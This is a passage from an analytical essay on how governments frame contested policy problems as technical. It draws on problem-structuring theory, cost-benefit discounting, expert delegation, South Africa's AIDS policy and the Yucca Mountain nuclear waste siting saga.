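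Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues found the same pattern with 10,527 people in 27 countries. Their message reduced misperceptions of the consensus by 0.47 of a standard deviation, but it shifted beliefs about climate change by at most 0.10 and had no direct effect on support for public action. The message worked better on people with right-leaning views and on people who trusted climate scientists less, because more of them had underestimated the consensus. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports a similar result for vaccination. A consensus message raised people's estimates of agreement among scientists by about 10 points, but the researchers found no causal link from those estimates to support for vaccination.

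People in these experiments accepted a correction about what scientists think and kept their policy views, but their own beliefs about the climate hardly changed. The experiments therefore never created a public that agreed on the facts, so they do not prove that the disputes are about values. One short message is also a weak test of what years of shared knowledge might do. The results count against the idea that people with opposing values are closed to facts, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask them what they would do if the facts were different. They are compatible with the 2011 experiment, because someone can distrust a single author who contradicts them and still be impressed to hear that almost all scientists agree.

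Kahan later went further against Sunstein, arguing that people use their intelligence to defend the beliefs of their group. If fear came from careless thinking, people who reason carefully should agree more with experts and with each other. In several studies, the Cultural Cognition Project reported instead that the people who scored highest on tests of deliberate reasoning were the most polarised about climate change, fracking and concealed handguns. But *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) tested Kahan's claim on a large probability sample of Americans and found no such association. If this finding is right, Sunstein's critics can no longer argue that better reasoning makes polarisation worse, but it doesn't follow that better reasoning would end it.

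### Can anyone sort problems at all?

Some scholars doubt that disputes can be sorted into those about facts and those about values, because the two are entangled. An engineer who calls a waste store "safe", for example, has estimated how much it will leak and also judged that so small a leak is acceptable. Hoppe and Turnbull themselves call problems hybrids of the two. This entanglement is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have removed all the values from a study, but a weaker objection to asking what would change a decision. Analysts can try different measures of safety or different sets of weights and see whether a different site ranks first, even if they cannot say exactly where the facts end.

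The result may also depend on who classifies the dispute. A ministry that wants to build can conclude that everyone agrees on the aim, while an opponent who wants to delay can insist that a technical detail, such as the thickness of a pipe, involves deep values. The four questions reduce this danger only if the parties answer for themselves and can see each other's answers. The parties also have to answer again from time to time, because a problem can change type.

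Scholars disagree about how to use the word "wicked". Rittel and Webber gave ten properties of a wicked problem, among them that it has no stopping point, that every attempt to solve it counts because nobody can undo it and try again, and that the planner has no right to be wrong. B. Guy Peters argued in *What is so wicked about wicked problems?* (2017) that few policy problems have all ten, although scholars apply the label to many. John Alford and Brian Head, in *Wicked and less wicked problems* (2017), objected to treating wickedness as all or nothing. They proposed grading problems by how complex the problem itself is and by how difficult the people involved make it to deal with. On their approach, a waste store with well-understood geology and hostile neighbours needs different treatment from one with poorly understood geology and cooperative neighbours.

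Turnbull and Hoppe go further in *Problematizing "wickedness"* (2019) and recommend abandoning the category of wicked problems. Their later paper on the politics of problem structuring replaces it with two matters of degree: how much about a problem remains open to question, and how far apart the people dealing with it are politically. They write, as a provocation, that any problem may turn out to be wicked if people question it thoroughly enough and have no plausible way to narrow the questions or the political distance.

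Enough questioning does seem able to unsettle anything, which creates a difficulty for anyone who accuses a government of solving the wrong problem, because a critic can always find a neglected disagreement, even about paving a road. Hoppe answers that the four types are ideal types, or simplified pure cases, of people's judgments about a situation. He also thinks some definitions of a problem are better than others. He expects a good one to fit a feasible solution and to promise a real improvement to most of the people with a direct stake and to others whom the policy affects indirectly.

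On this reading, a ministry that calls waste siting a structured problem is making a claim about what the people concerned know and want. The ministry can check whether the claim is true by asking them. A critic who calls road paving a value dispute must likewise be able to identify people who disagree about the road.

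## Why do governments treat contested problems as technical, and when are they right to?

Officials have ordinary reasons to prefer technical problems to political ones. Some of these reasons are good, and most would tempt even officials who don't want to mislead the public.

### Why officials prefer structured problems

Politicians and their officials have more information than they can absorb. Hoppe calls them "cognitive misers", people who want the best results for the least mental effort. A structured problem suits them because it limits how far they must search and how many options they must compare.

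Governments also have to account for what they decide. Hoppe adopts the psychologist Philip Tetlock's assumption that people in public life seek approval and status, and infers that they first look for a decision that will be acceptable to whoever has to support or defend it. In his advice to practitioners, he writes that government advisers first ask whether a piece of information could harm their minister. A minister who says that site A did better in the safety model is less exposed to criticism than one who says that the residents' objection mattered less than the money.

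Treating a problem as technical also lets a minister hand it to specialists who already have tools for it. Hoppe describes analysts who apply cost-benefit analysis and work through checklists of standard remedies for market and government failures. An economist who learns that a district objects to a waste storage site is likely to see an uncompensated cost and propose a payment.

Once a majority has accepted one definition of a problem, the people who drew it up have a further reason to keep it. They worked hard for the agreement, and they can't make progress on a problem whose definition keeps changing, so anyone who proposes another definition looks like a troublemaker. Hoppe therefore predicts that officials will call a problem structured if they can. If the conflict is too obvious for that, they will admit to uncertain knowledge or to disputed values, but seldom to both. They will tend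 to ignore information that complicates the picture, often without noticing.

Hoppe derives these predictions from assumptions about how people think and doesn't count cases. Head (2022), in *Wicked Problems in Public Policy*, lists seven strategies that governments have used to deal with awkward problems. Technocratic problem-solving is one, and avoiding the problem or denying that it exists is another.

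The historian Theodore Porter gave a different explanation in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He argued that officials turn to calculation when outsiders don't trust their judgement, and he called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". In 1936 the US Congress declared that the federal government should pay for flood control only if the benefits exceeded the costs. The Army Corps of Engineers, which built the dams, then faced challenges from railways, electricity companies and a rival agency, and responded with ever more uniform rules for counting benefits. French state engineers also calculated, but they belonged to a secure elite and could rely more on their own judgement.

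Porter's last chapter supports this with a contrasting case. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that leading high-energy physicists know each other's work well enough to judge it personally, and that formal marks of objectivity are secondary for them. If Porter is right, an official may understand that a choice depends on values and still need a number, because nobody would accept the official's word. Training officials to recognise type III errors would not remove that need.

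### Three ways to contain a conflict

Governments have established routines for turning a messy conflict into one they can handle. Hisschemöller's *Participation as Knowledge Production and the Limits of Democracy* describes three, which it calls ruling, negotiation and accommodation.

In ruling, the government treats the problem as structured and leaves it to experts. His example is Britain, and he draws on Jasanoff's study of the BSE (mad cow disease) scare. The public trusted advisers for their standing and integrity more than for their reasoning. The advisers often gave ministers their conclusions in confidence, and published reports rarely recorded dissent. This works as long as people agree that the issue is technical and the experts are impartial. When outsiders object, officials tend to classify the objection as emotional.

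Negotiation suits a conflict of interests, in which each party will accept less of one thing for more of another. Hisschemöller associates negotiation with the United States, where rival coalitions use science to strengthen their own positions. *Facility Siting and Public Opposition* blames past failures to site unwelcome facilities on a conventional process that "solves the wrong political problems", and proposes that developers negotiate compensation with the near neighbours. That could work for neighbours who mind the noise and the lorries, but those who believe the developer's safety figures are false may take an offer of money as a refusal to listen, and go to court.

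In accommodation, leaders agree to disagree about ends and look for means they can all accept. Dutch politicians governed this way from 1917 to 1967, when religious and political blocs lived largely separate lives. The leaders bargained out of sight of their own followers. Hisschemöller sees the same method in modern environmental policy, where ministries write documents about "sustainability" so abstract that nobody has to object. They also commission integrated risk assessments, whose jargon discourages the public from following the argument.

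Hisschemöller thinks democracies deal fairly well with conflicts of values and interests but badly with rival claims about facts. This is a hypothesis drawn from his own observations and other scholars' studies, and he has not tested it. Suppose a farmer near site A says that the ministry's groundwater model is wrong. Under ruling, officials would treat the objection as fear. Under negotiation, they would treat it as a bid for compensation, and under accommodation, as a conviction they should respect but needn't check. The last response makes the reverse error of treating a technical question as one of values, since measurements could show whether the farmer is right. If Hisschemöller is right, the same ministry could ignore people's values when it chooses a site and their factual claims when it handles their complaints. He recommends a fourth approach, problem structuring, which would make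 both kinds of disagreement explicit.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

Officials who screen out awkward information may not realize they are doing it. In *Dirty Rotten Strategies*, Mitroff and Silvers (2009) call it a type III error when people unintentionally trick themselves into solving the wrong problem, and a type IV error when they intentionally trick others into doing so. One deliberate strategy, which Hoppe and Turnbull quote from the book, is "saying that a problem is well-structured when it is actually ill-structured".

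One of the book's cases is American health care, where the industry strives for the most advanced technology in the world, which does not ensure good care for the largest number of people. A hospital director who sincerely believes that better scanners will fix this is making a type III error. A scanner manufacturer who knows that many patients can't afford a scan, but still tells legislators that image quality is the problem, is making a type IV error, even though the two might give the same speech.

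Without internal documents, outsiders can rarely prove that an official left a question out on purpose, but they can watch what happens when somebody points out the omission. An official who overlooked the question may add it to the study, while one who hid it has a reason to refuse. This is weak evidence, because stubborn people also refuse. Intent matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Better information might correct an honest mistake, but a deliberate omission calls for somebody with the power to demand the documents.

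### How an analysis closes a dispute, step by step

Technocratic closure doesn't require anyone to lie. A series of reasonable-looking choices can produce it, and the three waste sites show how.

The ministry first decides what the study will cover. Suppose it tells the analysts to compare only safety and cost, because it considers fairness a political matter for later. That instruction gives fairness a weight of zero, though nobody has argued that fairness is worth nothing. With safety weighted at 0.45 and cost at 0.55, site A scores 84.5, C scores 81, and B, the residents' preferred site, now comes last with 63.5.

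The anthropologist Tania Li, from whom Hoppe takes the phrase "rendering technical", studied this step in Indonesia. She argued that development experts define problems to match the remedies they can supply. World Bank staff who saw rural poverty as a weakness in how villages plan and cooperate could treat it by funding village projects and teaching people to manage them. They had no such remedy for the question of who owned the land. Li also observed that villagers sometimes rejected the experts' diagnosis and raised the question again, so defining a problem as technical doesn't guarantee that people will keep treating it as one.

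Next, the ministry lists the options as A, B and C. It doesn't list leaving the waste at the power stations for another fifty years, though some residents may want that. Levidow (2022) found a similar restriction in public assessments of genetically modified crops. Their organisers separated biotechnology from its alternatives, scientific issues from policy issues, and experts from lay people. The exercises helped to hold governments to account for how they regulated the crops, but not for the decision to pursue that kind of innovation. Some participants widened the discussion by challenging these boundaries.

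The analysts then need a measure of harm. Suppose they expect a store at site A to kill three workers and one neighbour over its lifetime, and a store at B to kill one worker and two neighbours. If they count every death equally, B is safer, with three deaths to A's four. If they count only the neighbours, because the workers chose the job and are paid extra for the danger, A is safer. Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, asks what kind of expertise could settle whether harm to workers matters as much as harm to other citizens, or harm to children as much as to adults. He also points out that regulators get radically different answers depending on whether they ask what would be best, what would be safe enough, or what is no worse than the worst current practice.

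After choosing a measure, analysts need weights, which decided between A and B in the original comparison, and a discount rate if the project is long-lived. Discounting converts a future sum into its value today. At an annual rate *r*, analysts divide a harm *t* years away by (1 + *r*)^*t*. A harm of 1 million in 100 years is worth about 370,000 today at 1 per cent, but only about 7,600 at 5 per cent.

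Suppose that a thicker container would prevent the harm and cost 50,000. At 1 per cent the analysts recommend it, and at 5 per cent they reject it as a waste of money. The recommendation changes at a rate of about 3 per cent. Even if the engineers agreed on everything about the container and the leak, the choice would still depend on this rate, which most readers of the report would never notice.

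Economists often calculate that number with the formula *r* = *δ* + *ηg*. Here *g* is how fast people's consumption will grow, *η* is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and *δ* is how much less a person's welfare counts just because they live later. Growth is a forecast, but *δ* is an ethical judgement, and *η* is partly one too. In his 2006 review of climate policy for the British government, Nicholas Stern set *δ* at 0.1 per cent, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, and arrived at a rate of about 1.4 per cent. William Nordhaus replied that the rate should match the returns people earn on investments, and preferred about 5.5 per cent. The harm of 1 million shrinks to about 249,000 at Stern's rate and to about 4,700 at Nordhaus's.

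A serious argument for the higher rate is that, if investments really return 5 per cent, the government could set aside 7,600 now and give the victims a million in a century, which is cheaper than buying the container. But somebody has to set the money aside and stop every later government from spending it, and the victims have to see money as making up for the harm. Neither seems likely if the harm is cancer.

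Finally, the analysts could report that site A is optimal and put the assumptions in an appendix. Or they could publish the fairness weight at which A and B tie, and add that the thicker container is worth buying at any discount rate below about 3 per cent and that the study did not consider leaving the waste where it is. Stirling (2008), in *"Opening up" and "closing down"*, calls the first approach closing down and the second opening up. He argues that public participation can close a debate down as easily as expert analysis can, because a sponsor can frame either to justify a decision. For example, a citizens' jury that may discuss only how to make site A acceptable has as little freedom as the analysts had.

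Stirling supports his case with Nobel-winning work in rational choice theory, which he takes to prove that no general form of analysis can guarantee a uniquely best answer. This gives good reason to doubt that a neutral formula could combine the taxpayers' ranking with the residents'. But a dispute can still have a best answer, since both groups would have ranked site D first.

A minister might also complain that a report full of conditional answers doesn't help someone who has to make a decision, and that opponents will use it to delay one. Stirling replies that governments will still make decisions, but more honestly, because they will no longer be able to present a political choice as a scientific finding. Stirling seems right about honesty, but it is less clear whether governments would decide as quickly.

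### The case for leaving it to experts

People sometimes share an aim but can't trust themselves, or their politicians, to pursue it. Low inflation is the standard example. A government facing an election is tempted to cut interest rates, which creates jobs for a while and raises prices later. If workers and firms expect this, they demand higher wages and set higher prices in advance, so the country gets the inflation without lasting gains in employment. An independent central bank avoids this problem because its officials don't have to win elections, so people can believe their promises to keep inflation low.

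Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers tested this in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), using figures for sixteen rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 per cent a year in West Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 per cent in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. They found no matching difference in growth or unemployment, so keeping inflation low seemed to do little harm to either. However, Germans remembered the hyperinflation of the 1920s and may have wanted both an independent bank and stable prices, so the bank's independence may explain less of West Germany's low inflation than the averages suggest.

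European integration is a larger example. Hoppe, who is usually critical of depoliticisation, calls the European Union a "most successful technocratic project" and credits *Writing the Rules for Europe* (2014), by Wolfram Kaiser and Johan Schot, with showing how technical treatment made it possible. Countries that had recently been at war could agree on common rules for coal and steel far more easily than on who should govern Europe. The rules gave their officials a reason to keep meeting, and each agreement made the next one easier. Hoppe also mentions the Union's apparent democratic deficit. The method produced cooperation that open bargaining over sovereignty probably would not have, but later voters could say that nobody had consulted them.

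The strongest defence of cost-benefit analysis is that it protects people who have no lobbyist. Sunstein argued in *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000) that it corrects errors in intuitive thinking about risk, such as forgetting that a rule against one danger may increase another. He also saw it as a check on interest groups. If officials must count everyone's gains and losses, an industry will find it harder to obtain a rule that harms everyone else much more than it helps the industry.

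Lead in American petrol is a good case for technical analysis. In 1982 the US administration considered loosening the limits on lead, as some refiners wanted. Analysts at the Environmental Protection Agency studied tightening them instead, and in 1985 reported that the benefits would exceed the costs by more than three to one, even without counting lower blood pressure in adults. The agency cut the limit from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1. The children who absorbed the lead could hardly have lobbied for this. But the refiners could have paid for a rival study, so this kind of analysis protects the public only when people outside the industry can check the figures.

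Expert rule can also be defended on grounds of fairness. Hisschemöller thinks the claim that it is indispensable to a liberal democracy is defensible. He follows the political theorist Yaron Ezrahi, who argued that technical standards make the use of power less personal. For example, an inspector who must close any restaurant that exceeds a published bacteria count can't easily make an exception for a friend.

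### What the reverse error costs

Officials who put a factual question up for negotiation give an advantage to whoever can keep negotiating longest. Suppose a sea wall would save 100,000 people $200 each a year in flood damage, after the cost of the wall, but would cost 300 owners of beach houses $10,000 each a year in lost rent. The total gain is $20 million a year and the total loss is $3 million, but each owner has fifty times as much at stake as each person the wall protects, so the owners are more likely to attend a public hearing. The economist Mancur Olson explained this pattern in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

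If the hearing can also vote on how fast the sea is rising, the owners have a reason to argue that it isn't rising. If any one owner can veto the wall, that owner can demand a large payment for agreeing to it. Every year of delay costs the public a net 17 million. Hisschemöller reports a related worry among critics of public participation, that because established interests have better information and communicate more skilfully, a dialogue may draw even more attention to views that are already powerful. Delay is expensive even when a dispute really is about values, as it has been for American taxpayers in the stalemate over nuclear waste.

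South Africa's response to AIDS is one of the best-documented cases of the reverse error, treating a technical question as a dispute over values. In 2000 President Thabo Mbeki convened an advisory panel that seated mainstream scientists beside people who denied that HIV causes AIDS. He defended the dissenters' right to be heard and argued that Africa should not simply copy Western answers. Those are serious values, but they had no bearing on whether HIV causes AIDS, which researchers had already settled. A 1999 trial in Uganda had shown that one dose of the drug nevirapine for a mother and one for her baby cut transmission by nearly half, compared with a short course of an older drug. The manufacturer offered nevirapine free, but the government restricted it to a few pilot sites.

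In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (2008), Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard compared the number of people who received the drugs from 2000 to 2005 with the number a feasible programme could have reached. They concluded that the delay had caused more than 330,000 deaths, and that nevirapine would have protected 35,000 babies who were born with HIV.

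These figures depend on what counts as feasible. By 2005 the drugs reached less than a quarter of the South Africans who needed them, compared with 71 per cent in Namibia and 85 per cent in Botswana, but both neighbours have far fewer people to treat. The government also raised concerns about the drugs' cost and side effects, which were legitimate subjects for debate. Even if the estimate is double the true number, the delay killed about 165,000 people.

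### When delegation is defensible

Both errors can do great harm, so no single style of government is safe for every problem. Daviter (2017) compares three strategies for wicked problems in *Coping, taming or solving* and argues that none is always the most suitable. The examples above suggest four conditions under which a government can reasonably leave a decision to experts. The Bank of England, which has set British interest rates since 1997, comes close to meeting them.

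The people concerned should agree on the ends before a government treats a problem as technical. In Britain the elected government sets the inflation target, now 2 per cent, and a Bank of England committee chooses the interest rate to reach it. Most people want low and stable inflation. They agree less about how many jobs to risk to bring it down quickly, so the experts still make some choices about values. The South African government could have met this condition easily, because practically everyone wanted fewer babies to be born with HIV.

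It also helps if somebody can reverse the decision. The committee can raise interest rates at one meeting and cut them at the next, although a firm that went bankrupt in between won't reopen. Burying nuclear waste is much harder to undo. But waiting can also do irreversible harm, as it did to the infected babies, so officials need to compare the damage from a wrong decision with the damage from making no decision.

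The experts should make their value choices visible. The Bank publishes how each member of its committee voted. In 2003 the White House budget office told US agencies to report costs and benefits at discount rates of both 3 and 7 per cent. Under that rule, the harm of 1 million in a century would have appeared as about 52,000 at the lower rate and about 1,200 at the higher one. A reader would have seen that a container costing 50,000 was worth buying at 3 per cent but not at 7.

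Finally, people who think the experts are wrong need somebody else to appeal to. In Britain they can ask Parliament to change the target or the law. In South Africa, activists in the Treatment Action Campaign took the government to the Constitutional Court, which in July 2002 ordered it to make nevirapine available beyond the pilot sites. The judges had to decide whether the government's reasons for withholding the drug were good enough, which didn't require them to discover anything about it.

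An appeal is worth less if it covers only part of the decision. Hisschemöller credits British public inquiries with paying close attention to citizens' arguments, but the inspector in charge decides which arguments count as expert claims. A resident may get a careful hearing for an objection to the safety figures but none for an objection to the question itself.

A national waste store as a whole meets few of these conditions, because people disagree about the goals and no later government could easily dig the waste up again. But a government can delegate only the technical parts of a problem. It can let metallurgists estimate how fast a container corrodes, and let parliament decide whether a district may refuse the store.

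## What went wrong at Yucca Mountain?

Yucca Mountain is a ridge of volcanic rock in the Nevada desert, roughly 90 miles from Las Vegas, where the United States government planned to bury spent fuel from nuclear power plants. Federal scientists studied for decades whether the rock could hold the waste, but the site never opened. The case looks like a type III error, because the scientists were working on one question while many Nevadans were asking another. But Congress also used its power against a politically weak state, and there were serious doubts about the geology.

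### The bargain of 1982

Federal experts at first saw nuclear waste as an engineering problem. *Underlying Yucca Mountain* (Macfarlane, 2003) traces this view to a 1957 National Academy of Sciences report. The Atomic Energy Commission later chose a salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, without first getting the town or the state to agree. Within two years it faced local opposition, doubts about whether anyone could plug the old boreholes above the mine, and the unexplained disappearance of a large volume of water at a nearby mine.

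In 1979 a group of officials reviewing the programme for President Carter proposed "consultation and concurrence". The government would consult a state at each stage and proceed only if the state agreed, which came close to giving states a veto. Congress chose a weaker version in the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which promised states "consultation and cooperation". A state could object to the final choice of site, but Congress could overrule it by a vote of both houses.

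The Act offered the states some fairness in other ways. According to Macfarlane, it called for at least two stores, one in the west and one in the east. The Department of Energy had to nominate at least five sites for the first store and recommend three for detailed study, including shafts dug to the depth of the store, before anybody chose one. Electricity companies would pay a fee on nuclear power, and in return the department would start taking their waste by the end of January 1998.

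### How the department ranked five sites

The Department of Energy first tried to rank the five sites in 1984, using three simple scoring methods. Its draft reports drew more than 20,000 comments, many of them about those methods. The department therefore carried out a multiattribute utility analysis, a formal version of weighted scoring (Department of Energy, 1986). Merkhofer and Keeney (1987) explained in *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites* that the analysis was meant to help the department choose three sites for studies that might cost up to $1 billion each.

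Six panels of specialists estimated the effects of building a waste repository at each site. Four senior managers in the department's waste office supplied the value judgements. Neither group saw the other's figures until analysts combined them. This process separated facts from values very carefully, but all the value judgements came from officials of the agency that had to build the repository.

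To assess the roughly eighty years before the repository would close, the panels used fourteen measures. Eight counted deaths among workers and the public, three covered environmental damage, one covered disruption to nearby communities, and two covered financial costs. The managers then decided how much the government should pay to avoid each kind of harm. They chose $1 million for a worker's death, $4 million for a death among the public, $100 million for the worst level of damage to scenery, and $500 million for the worst disruption to communities.

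The analysts added up these sums for each site, in millions of dollars, and converted the total into a utility:

utility = 121 − total ÷ 200

Yucca Mountain's total was 9,054, so its utility was 121 − 45.3, or 75.7. The two constants only fit the results to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Site and rock | Deaths | Environment and communities | Building, running and transport | Total ($ million) | Utility |
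|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada (volcanic tuff) | 83 | 71 | 8,900 | 9,054 | 75.7 |
| Richton Dome, Mississippi (salt) | 64 | 139 | 9,970 | 10,173 | 70.1 |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas (salt) | 74 | 119 | 10,620 | 10,813 | 66.9 |
| Davis Canyon, Utah (salt) | 80 | 220 | 11,640 | 11,940 | 61.3 |
| Hanford, Washington (basalt) | 120 | 23 | 14,350 | 14,492 | 48.5 |

Cost determined the ranking, because the sites differed by up to $5.45 billion in cost but by at most $158 million in everything else combined. The analysts also scored leaks over the 100,000 years after closure, which most people would probably consider the main danger, but these scores hardly affected the ranking because every site scored above 99.7 out of 100. Yucca Mountain fell out of the top three only under pessimistic assumptions about leaks, and then only if the period after closure carried more than about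 35 per cent of the weight.

The secretary of energy, John Herrington, recommended Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith County and Hanford, which had ranked first, third and fifth. The Department of Energy's *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986) gives his reasons. The department's own guidelines placed cost among the least important considerations, and the cost estimates were still rough. The sites also had different kinds of rock, so a flaw in one kind would not rule out all three.

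Leaving out the two money measures puts the secretary's three sites at the top, with Hanford first at a total of 142, followed by Yucca Mountain at 154 and Deaf Smith County at 193. But the panels expected 43 workers to die in accidents at Hanford and 18 at Yucca Mountain. The analysts had tested how the health figures changed when every death was counted at five times the managers' price. Using that higher price and leaving out money moves Hanford from first place to last and puts Richton Dome first. Hanford's place on the list therefore depended on ignoring the cost of the store while keeping the managers' prices for deaths.

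The secretary had some good reasons for not following the ranking. He was right to distrust the early cost estimates, since in 2008 the department put the cost of the whole programme at about $96 billion, although for a larger store. Choosing a varied group of sites is also sensible when one may fail. The academy's reviewers had said that the method was mainly useful for showing what was at stake in a decision, and should not make the decision itself. Still, people in Washington state could reasonably ask what the analysis was for if the site it ranked last could be among the three chosen.

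The analysts deliberately left out fairness, including fairness between people who benefit from nuclear power and people in other states, because they thought the sites differed too little on it to affect the ranking. Yet Mississippi and Washington had nuclear power plants, while Nevada and Utah had none. Fairness would have moved Yucca Mountain out of first place only if it had counted against the site by at least $1.1 billion more than against Richton Dome. That is over twice what the managers would pay to avoid the worst disruption to communities, so with their weights, including fairness probably would not have changed which site came first. Nobody asked Nevadans for their weights, which might have been different.

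### From three sites to one, and then to none

On the day he announced the three sites, Herrington postponed work on the second store indefinitely. ExchangeMonitor's *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986) reported the postponement under a headline warning that it endangered the whole programme. The department had been considering twelve areas of granite for the second store, in the south-east, the north-east and the upper Midwest, according to Rechard, Jenkins-Smith and Gupta (2025) in *Past Approaches for Spent Nuclear Fuel, Transuranic, and High-Level Waste Disposal*. The western states had now lost the assurance that the east would take a share of the waste.

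In December 1987 Congress amended the Act and told the department to study Yucca Mountain alone, which was much cheaper than studying three sites. Macfarlane adds that the government already owned the land, that nuclear weapons tests had contaminated the area next to it, and that Nevada had few people and two junior senators. The two sites Congress dropped were in Texas and Washington, the home states of the House Speaker and majority leader. Edward Markey, a congressman who opposed the choice, later said that Congress had told the agencies to find out whether "our political decision was scientifically supportable".

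In 2002 President George W. Bush approved the site, Nevada's governor objected, and Congress overruled him. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008. Two years later, under President Obama, it asked to withdraw the application because it considered the site unworkable, though it did not say the site was unsafe. The licensing board refused the request, but Congress stopped paying for the project and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspended its review. A court ordered the commission to resume, and in October 2014 its staff concluded that the design met the safety rules for the period after closure. In January 2015 the staff still advised against allowing construction, because the department had not secured the land and water rights it needed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), the first Trump administration asked for money to revive the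 project three years in a row, and Congress refused each time. Yucca Mountain is still the only site the law allows for a permanent nuclear waste store.

Meanwhile the waste has stayed where it was. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites in the United States* (2026), updated in November, counts 80 storage sites. Of these, 26 have no operating reactor, and so no electricity sales to help pay for guarding the waste. The department missed its 1998 deadline and the companies sued. By the end of September 2025 the government had paid them and other reactor owners $12.2 billion in settlements and court awards. That money comes from taxpayers rather than from the fees the companies paid, and none of it has paid for disposal. The department has since signed agreements with five other states to explore new nuclear sites.

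### Predicting a million years

Regulators had to decide how long the repository must keep people safe. In 1992 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to write a standard for Yucca Mountain based on advice from the National Academy of Sciences. The academy's panel found no scientific reason to stop at 10,000 years, and thought analysts could assess most of the relevant processes for about a million. In 2001 the agency chose 10,000 years anyway, and limited the radiation dose for a person living nearby to 15 millirems a year. Nevada sued, and in 2004 a federal court rejected the 10,000-year cut-off because it did not follow the academy's advice. In 2008 the agency kept the 15-millirem limit for the first 10,000 years and added a yearly limit of 100 millirems from then until a million years after closure.

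The cut-off mattered because the waste containers would eventually corrode. According to Macfarlane, the department's own calculations showed that without the containers, people nearby would receive 500 millirems by 2,000 years after closure. With the containers, the dose would peak at 800 millirems a year, but only after 200,000 years, so the peak would not have counted under the 10,000-year rule. Research can estimate when people will be exposed, but whether to take those people into account is a value judgment.

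The newer standard still allows people in the distant future almost seven times the dose it allows earlier generations. The agency defended this by citing the growing uncertainty of the predictions and international limits on public exposure. Uncertainty is a good reason to put less trust in predictions about the distant future, but it doesn't obviously justify letting later generations bear a larger risk.

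To make such a prediction, analysts list everything they think could affect the store, such as earthquakes, corrosion and a wetter climate. They give each a range of possible values, run the model many times and average the doses. In the 2008 licence application, the highest average dose predicted over the million years was about 2 millirems a year. The figure had fallen from the earlier 800 because engineers and analysts had changed the design and their assumptions.

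A calculation like this can show which parts of a design matter most, and it can rule out a design that fails even under favourable assumptions. But analysts can't wait long enough to see whether the result was right, and they can't be sure they included every process that could affect the dose. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the model is right and the dose is 2 millirems, and a 5 per cent chance that a process nobody thought of would raise it to 1,000. The expected dose is then 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1,000, or about 52 millirems, of which 50 come from the process missing from the model.

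The rules also require analysts to assume that people near the mountain will live much as they do now, because nobody can predict how they will live in 500,000 years. The commission's staff could therefore establish that the design met the rules under the rules' assumptions, which is useful to know but less than most people mean by "safe".

### What no model could answer

Many Nevadans objected that the plan was unfair. Their state has never had a nuclear power plant, and most American reactors are in the eastern half of the country. The government had already carried out more than 900 nuclear tests at the site next to the mountain. Officials saw the resulting contamination as a reason to put the waste there, because the land had few other uses, while many residents saw it as evidence that Nevada had done its share. Agreeing about the contamination would not have resolved this dispute.

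The Western Shoshone, a Native American people, denied that the government had the right to use the land. They argue that their 1863 treaty with the United States let settlers cross and mine their territory but did not give it up. In 1977 a federal commission awarded them about $26 million for the land, but they refused the money. The Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that they had legally been paid once the money reached an account the government held for them. Geological studies could not settle whether a people can lose its land through a payment it has refused.

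The 1986 analysis included a measure of damage to cultural sites. It treated an Indian burial ground as one historical property of major significance, in the same class as a community's first town hall. At the worst level on the scale, a repository would do major and irreparable damage to four such properties. The managers would pay $20 million to prevent that, a fifth of what they would pay to protect scenery. They valued the expected damage at Yucca Mountain at $4.6 million. Even with a higher price, the analysis would have treated the Western Shoshone as owners of damaged property rather than as a nation entitled to refuse the repository.

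Nevadans also distrusted the department, and had some reason to. In 1986 its analysts wrote that it would not rely on containers to compensate for "major deficiencies in the natural barriers". By Macfarlane's account, the department later attributed more than 99 per cent of the site's ability to hold the waste for 10,000 years to the containers, and 0.1 per cent to the geology. She also writes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission originally required a site below the water table, then dropped the requirement once the department had picked a location above it, and that in 2001 the department replaced its list of conditions that would disqualify a site with a single model of the whole system.

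The department argued that separate conditions would hide how the rock and the containers worked together. This is a reasonable engineering argument, since a good container can make up for mediocre rock. But Nevada saw the department changing the test after learning that its site might fail, and sued. A new safety figure from the same department was unlikely to restore trust. And if the containers provide nearly all the protection, Nevadans can ask why the waste has to be stored in Nevada.

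### How far does the diagnosis fit?

The type III error explains part of this history. The department left fairness out of its analysis in 1986, and after 1987 its scientists spent two decades studying whether the mountain could hold the waste, while Nevada disputed the government's right to put it there. Nevada remained opposed after the staff's favourable findings in 2014. A dispute mainly about values would explain this, but so would distrust of the whole process.

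There were also disputes about facts. Water had reached the depth of the proposed store much faster than the department's scientists expected. Macfarlane points out that spent fuel is more stable where there is little oxygen, as in wet rock deep underground, than in the air in Yucca Mountain's tunnels. Partly for this reason, most other countries plan to bury their waste below the water table. The region also has earthquakes and young volcanoes, and researchers at the nearby weapons test site found that tiny particles in groundwater can carry plutonium a long way. These were questions for geologists and chemists, and dismissing them as cover for Nevada's politics would have been the opposite mistake, treating a technical question as a dispute about values.

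The project had some local support. Nye County, where the mountain is, wanted the jobs and investment. In 2012 its commissioners told the energy secretary that the county consented to host the repository, while the state government still refused. So the conflict was partly about whose consent should count, which is another question about values, and the department's models did not address it.

The 1987 decision fits the diagnosis least well, because Congress knew the question was political. Its leaders knew they were choosing a state that couldn't stop them. Rechard and colleagues report that Americans surveyed in 2013 generally preferred experts to find feasible sites before a social decision was made. Congress reversed that order with Yucca Mountain, settling on the site and then asking experts whether it was feasible. In 2002 the energy secretary told the public that his support for the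 site rested on "sound science". This was technocratic closure, because he presented Congress's largely political choice as what the science required.

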